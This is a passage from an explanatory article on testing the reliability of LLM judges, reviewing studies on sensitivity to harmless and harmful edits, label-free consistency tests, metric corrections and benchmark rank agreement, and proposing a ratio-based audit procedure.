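Khan and colleagues call single-output scoring the most robust method under harmless edits, and its figures are the highest for both sets of those edits. But with the plain prompt, its scores also stayed the same after 40% of the errors in written answers and 52% of those in images. Across individual judges and prompts, it missed between 24.6% and 56.3% of errors.

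Much of the method's advantage in stability is therefore false robustness, because its scores change less often after any edit, harmful or not. It isn't a pure case, though, because the scores weren't stable under the plain prompt, where 54% of harmless edits to written answers changed them. The scores also changed slightly more often after real errors than after harmless edits, by 6 points for written answers and 10 for images.

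Naming the criteria, such as accuracy or relevance, seems to help judges catch errors, but this may be partly because a judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one. The study counts an error as missed only if every relevant score stays the same. Scores also changed more often after harmless edits, by about as much. The gap between the columns shrank slightly for written answers and stayed the same for images.

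Another weakness of counting unchanged scores is that any change after an error counts as a detection, even if the score rose or only changed because of noise. A judge that picked scores at random from a ten-point scale would "detect" about 90% of the errors. Khan and colleagues limited the noise by setting the temperature to zero where they could, but counting the scores that fell would have been more informative.

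They recommend side-by-side comparison as the most reliable method because it misses the fewest errors. The results for harmless edits weaken that advice. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the original written answer in 84% of the pairs with a real error and in 85% of the pairs where both versions deserved the same mark. For images, the figures were 67% and 72%. The judges evidently either detected the edits or preferred the originals for some other reason, but these figures don't show that they could tell harmful edits from harmless ones. The annotators may also have forgiven small flaws in the harmless edits that the judges noticed.

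Khan and colleagues had another model read the Gemini judge's written justifications, and it found some errors mentioned there that the scores didn't reflect. This happened more often when the judge scored single outputs. In those cases, the score left out information the judge already had, much as rounding hides small differences.

### Order-swapping and transitivity without labels

Making harmful edits and having people check them is expensive. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tried to avoid the cost with Sage, a test that needs no human labels. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares six answers in pairs, which makes 15 pairs, and sees each pair in both orders. Let y_ij be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when it sees i first and j second, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. Sage then calculates two figures, for which lower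 is better:

IPI = share of the 15 pairs for which y_ij ≠ −y_ji

TOV = smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed

Intra-pair instability (IPI) rises when a verdict depends on the order in which the answers are shown. Weak total order violation (TOV) also rises when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The judge's prompt offers a tie as one of three verdicts. If a judge always answers "tie", y_ij and y_ji are both 0, and since 0 = −0, IPI is 0. A six-way tie is also a valid ranking under the definition, so TOV is 0 as well. This judge would get a perfect result on Sage without reading any answers.

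| Judge | IPI | TOV |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "tie" | 0 | 0 |
| Always prefers the longer answer | 0 | 0 |
| Always prefers the answer shown first | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy set | 0.072 | 1.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard set | 0.250 | 4.079 |

Sage detects a judge that always picks the first answer, so the only constant judge it misses is one that always declares a tie.

Feng and colleagues argue that Sage can stand in for a test of accuracy because, if the correct verdicts form a consistent ranking, a judge must have made at least as many errors as its TOV. This is true, but a judge with a TOV of 0 can still have made errors. Their empirical evidence is better. Across 13 judges, IPI had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar and 0.89 on RewardBench2, two benchmarks with known correct answers. Consistency was therefore a good guide to accuracy for ordinary judges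 like these, which all had an IPI of at least 0.07 and so did not answer "tie" every time.

It would be a worse guide for anyone using Sage to improve a judge. Having judges write a rubric for each question before comparing the answers reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Those reductions could come from better judgement or from calling ties more often.

Sage's own answer sets can show whether a judge's ties are correct or a sign that it has collapsed. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters, so a judge that ties most of those pairs has collapsed. In the hard set, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so many ties may be correct. Publishing the tie rate on each set alongside IPI and TOV would expose judges that do well on those metrics by declaring ties, without requiring any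 human labels.

### Lowering sensitivity without losing the ranking

Trying to make an evaluator steadier can easily flatten the differences between its scores by accident. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) added a second condition to guard against this in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, a study of five evaluators that score how well a caption fits an image. The five included CLIPScore, a widely used similarity measure, and a judge based on GPT-5. Turning the image upside down raised scores by about 6% to 8%, and moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7% to 9%. In 96.6% of 480 pairs of original and altered versions, most people who compared the two judged them equally good.

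Their correction measures how much an item's score moves under each family of harmless changes, and subtracts a multiple of that amount:

corrected score = score − λ × (weighted sum of the item's typical changes)

A larger λ means a stronger correction. They chose the smallest λ that substantially reduced sensitivity while keeping the evaluator's rank correlation with two other evaluators, UMIC and FLEUR, within 0.01 of the original value. The typical change fell from about 6.8% to 3.1% for spatial edits, and from 3.4% to 2.2% for cultural adjectives such as "American" or "African".

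The correlation condition rules out collapse, because scores that no longer separated the captions would stop correlating with anything. But it doesn't rule out compression, which shrinks the effect of harmless edits without changing any rank correlation. Correlation with UMIC and FLEUR is also weak evidence of quality, since both are among the five evaluators whose scores changed when images were turned upside down.

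Two other results suggest that the correction did more than compress the scores. It preserved accuracy on captions for which people had stated a preference, and it made harmless edits less likely to reverse the order of two captioning systems with nearly equal scores. Before the correction, moving the object reversed about 36% of such comparisons under CLIPScore. Compression alone can't change which of two systems is ahead, so the drop in reversals is a real improvement if the same pairs of systems were compared before and after.

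### Large differences and small ones

A judge may pass a paired test only because the harmful changes are very large. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found the same problem in how developers validate automatic chatbot rankings. AlpacaEval, for example, has an LLM judge compare each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed reference model's, and reports how often the chatbot wins. Its developers showed that the resulting ranking closely matches the one from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots.

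Xu and colleagues recalculated how well the two rankings matched for pairs of chatbots with similar AlpacaEval scores. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts τ to the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Pairs included (length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0) | Kendall's τ | Same order as people |
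|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.869 | 93% |
| Less than 10 points apart | 0.730 | 87% |
| Less than 5 points apart | 0.517 | 76% |
| Less than 2 points apart | 0.196 | 60% |

Researchers typically report improvements of about 2 points on AlpacaEval, a range in which its ranking agrees with people only slightly more often than chance. Some decline in agreement is unavoidable because Xu and colleagues selected pairs that the judge scored as close, and the human ranking is also least certain for similar chatbots. Even so, a correlation of 0.87 over all pairs gives a developer no assurance about a 2-point gain.

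Saturation is one possible cause. If the reference model is far better than two chatbots, it beats both on every prompt, and they tie at a win rate of zero even if one is clearly better. But changing the reference didn't solve the problem for AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues tried 20 reference models from four levels of ability, and the average τ for pairs less than 2 points apart stayed between −0.01 and 0.14. WildBench, a similar benchmark, did better by combining three references. Its τ for close pairs was 0.46 with all three and no higher than 0 with any one alone, although these figures come from only 21 chatbots.

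A paired test of a single judge therefore needs some damage about as small as the differences the user cares about.

*BabelJudge* (2026) shows how to vary the amount of damage with a severity setting, s. One edit removes the last fraction s of an answer's sentences, and another moves sentences out of order with probability s. Others alter numbers or delete names. Another pads the answer with repeated sentences, which makes it longer but worse, so a judge that rewards length will raise its score.

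### An audit procedure

These experiments suggest the following procedure for someone who is deciding whether to trust a judge.

1. Collect items of known and varied quality, including some that differ by as little as the user needs to detect. Score them once and check the spread, the ICC and, if there are labels, the AUROC.
2. Send the identical prompts again several times. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses ten repeats, and ten more with a meaningless random string added to the prompt, as a floor for its other tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues use repeat agreement in the same way.
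3. Rewrite the items and, separately, the instructions, without changing what the correct score should be. Have people check a sample.
4. Damage the items at several levels of severity, and have people check that each level is worse than the one before.
5. Run the whole test on a judge with a deliberate bias, such as an instruction to reward formal style, and on a program that always gives the same score. The test should flag both.
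6. Divide the average fall in score after damage by the average size of the change after a harmless rewrite.

The table works through the last step with invented numbers for two judges on a ten-point scale.

| Average change in score (invented) | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmless rewrite | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fall after mild damage | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fall after moderate damage | 1.2 | 0.1 |
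| Fall after severe damage | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Severe damage ÷ harmless rewrite | 5 | 1 |

Severe damage moves Judge D's scores no more than a paraphrase does (0.1 / 0.1 = 1), and a paraphrase moves them no more than asking again does. A test of rewording alone would miss this and make Judge D look five times as robust as Judge C. Judge C's scores move five times as much after severe damage as after a paraphrase (2.5 / 0.5 = 5). Mild damage moves them only 0.8 times as much as a paraphrase does, so one score from Judge C can't reliably separate two answers that differ by that little.

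Dividing also removes the effect of compression, because squeezing the scores into a narrower range shrinks both changes by the same factor.

### Ways the audit can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that a supposedly harmless rewrite changes the meaning. A good judge then responds to a real difference, which makes it look unstable and lowers its ratio. This may have happened when GPT-4o mini paraphrased the schoolchildren's essays. The opposite mistake is a change that is meant to lower the score but does no harm under the criterion, such as cutting a redundant last paragraph. This makes the judge look insensitive.

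The direction of the change also matters. If the tester counts only the size of score changes after damage, a judge that scores at random gets a ratio of about 1, because its scores move by the same amount on average after any edit. If the tester subtracts rises from falls, they cancel out and the ratio drops to about 0.

The ratio is unreliable when score changes are very small. A constant judge gives 0 / 0, which should count as a failure, like an undefined ICC. With few items, a judge that rarely changes its score may by chance show no change under rewriting, which makes the ratio infinite. Reporting both averages next to the ratio makes both cases visible.

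The ratio is less useful for verdicts than for scores. A saturated judge might change its verdict on 0.2% of harmless rewrites and 2% of badly damaged items. Its ratio would be 10, twice Judge C's, although it passes nearly all the bad items. The average judge in Chen and colleagues' study has a ratio of almost 6 but misses two-thirds of the real changes. A test of verdicts also has to set a minimum for the share of damaged items that the judge catches.

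Ratios from different tests aren't comparable, because heavier damage raises the ratio of any judge whose scores respond to it. A fair comparison of two judges uses the same items, rewrites and damage for both.

The deliberately biased judge can also pass when it should fail. The rewrites may barely vary the style it was told to reward, or its scores may have risen so far above the pass mark that the bias doesn't show in its verdicts, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash in the paper-reviewing experiment. In either case, a low figure for harmless rewrites is not yet evidence that the real judge is robust.

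A judge that scores by length will get a high ratio if the damage shortens the answers and the paraphrases don't. Matching the lengths of the damaged and paraphrased answers prevents this, and padded answers like those in *BabelJudge* reveal whether a judge scores by length.
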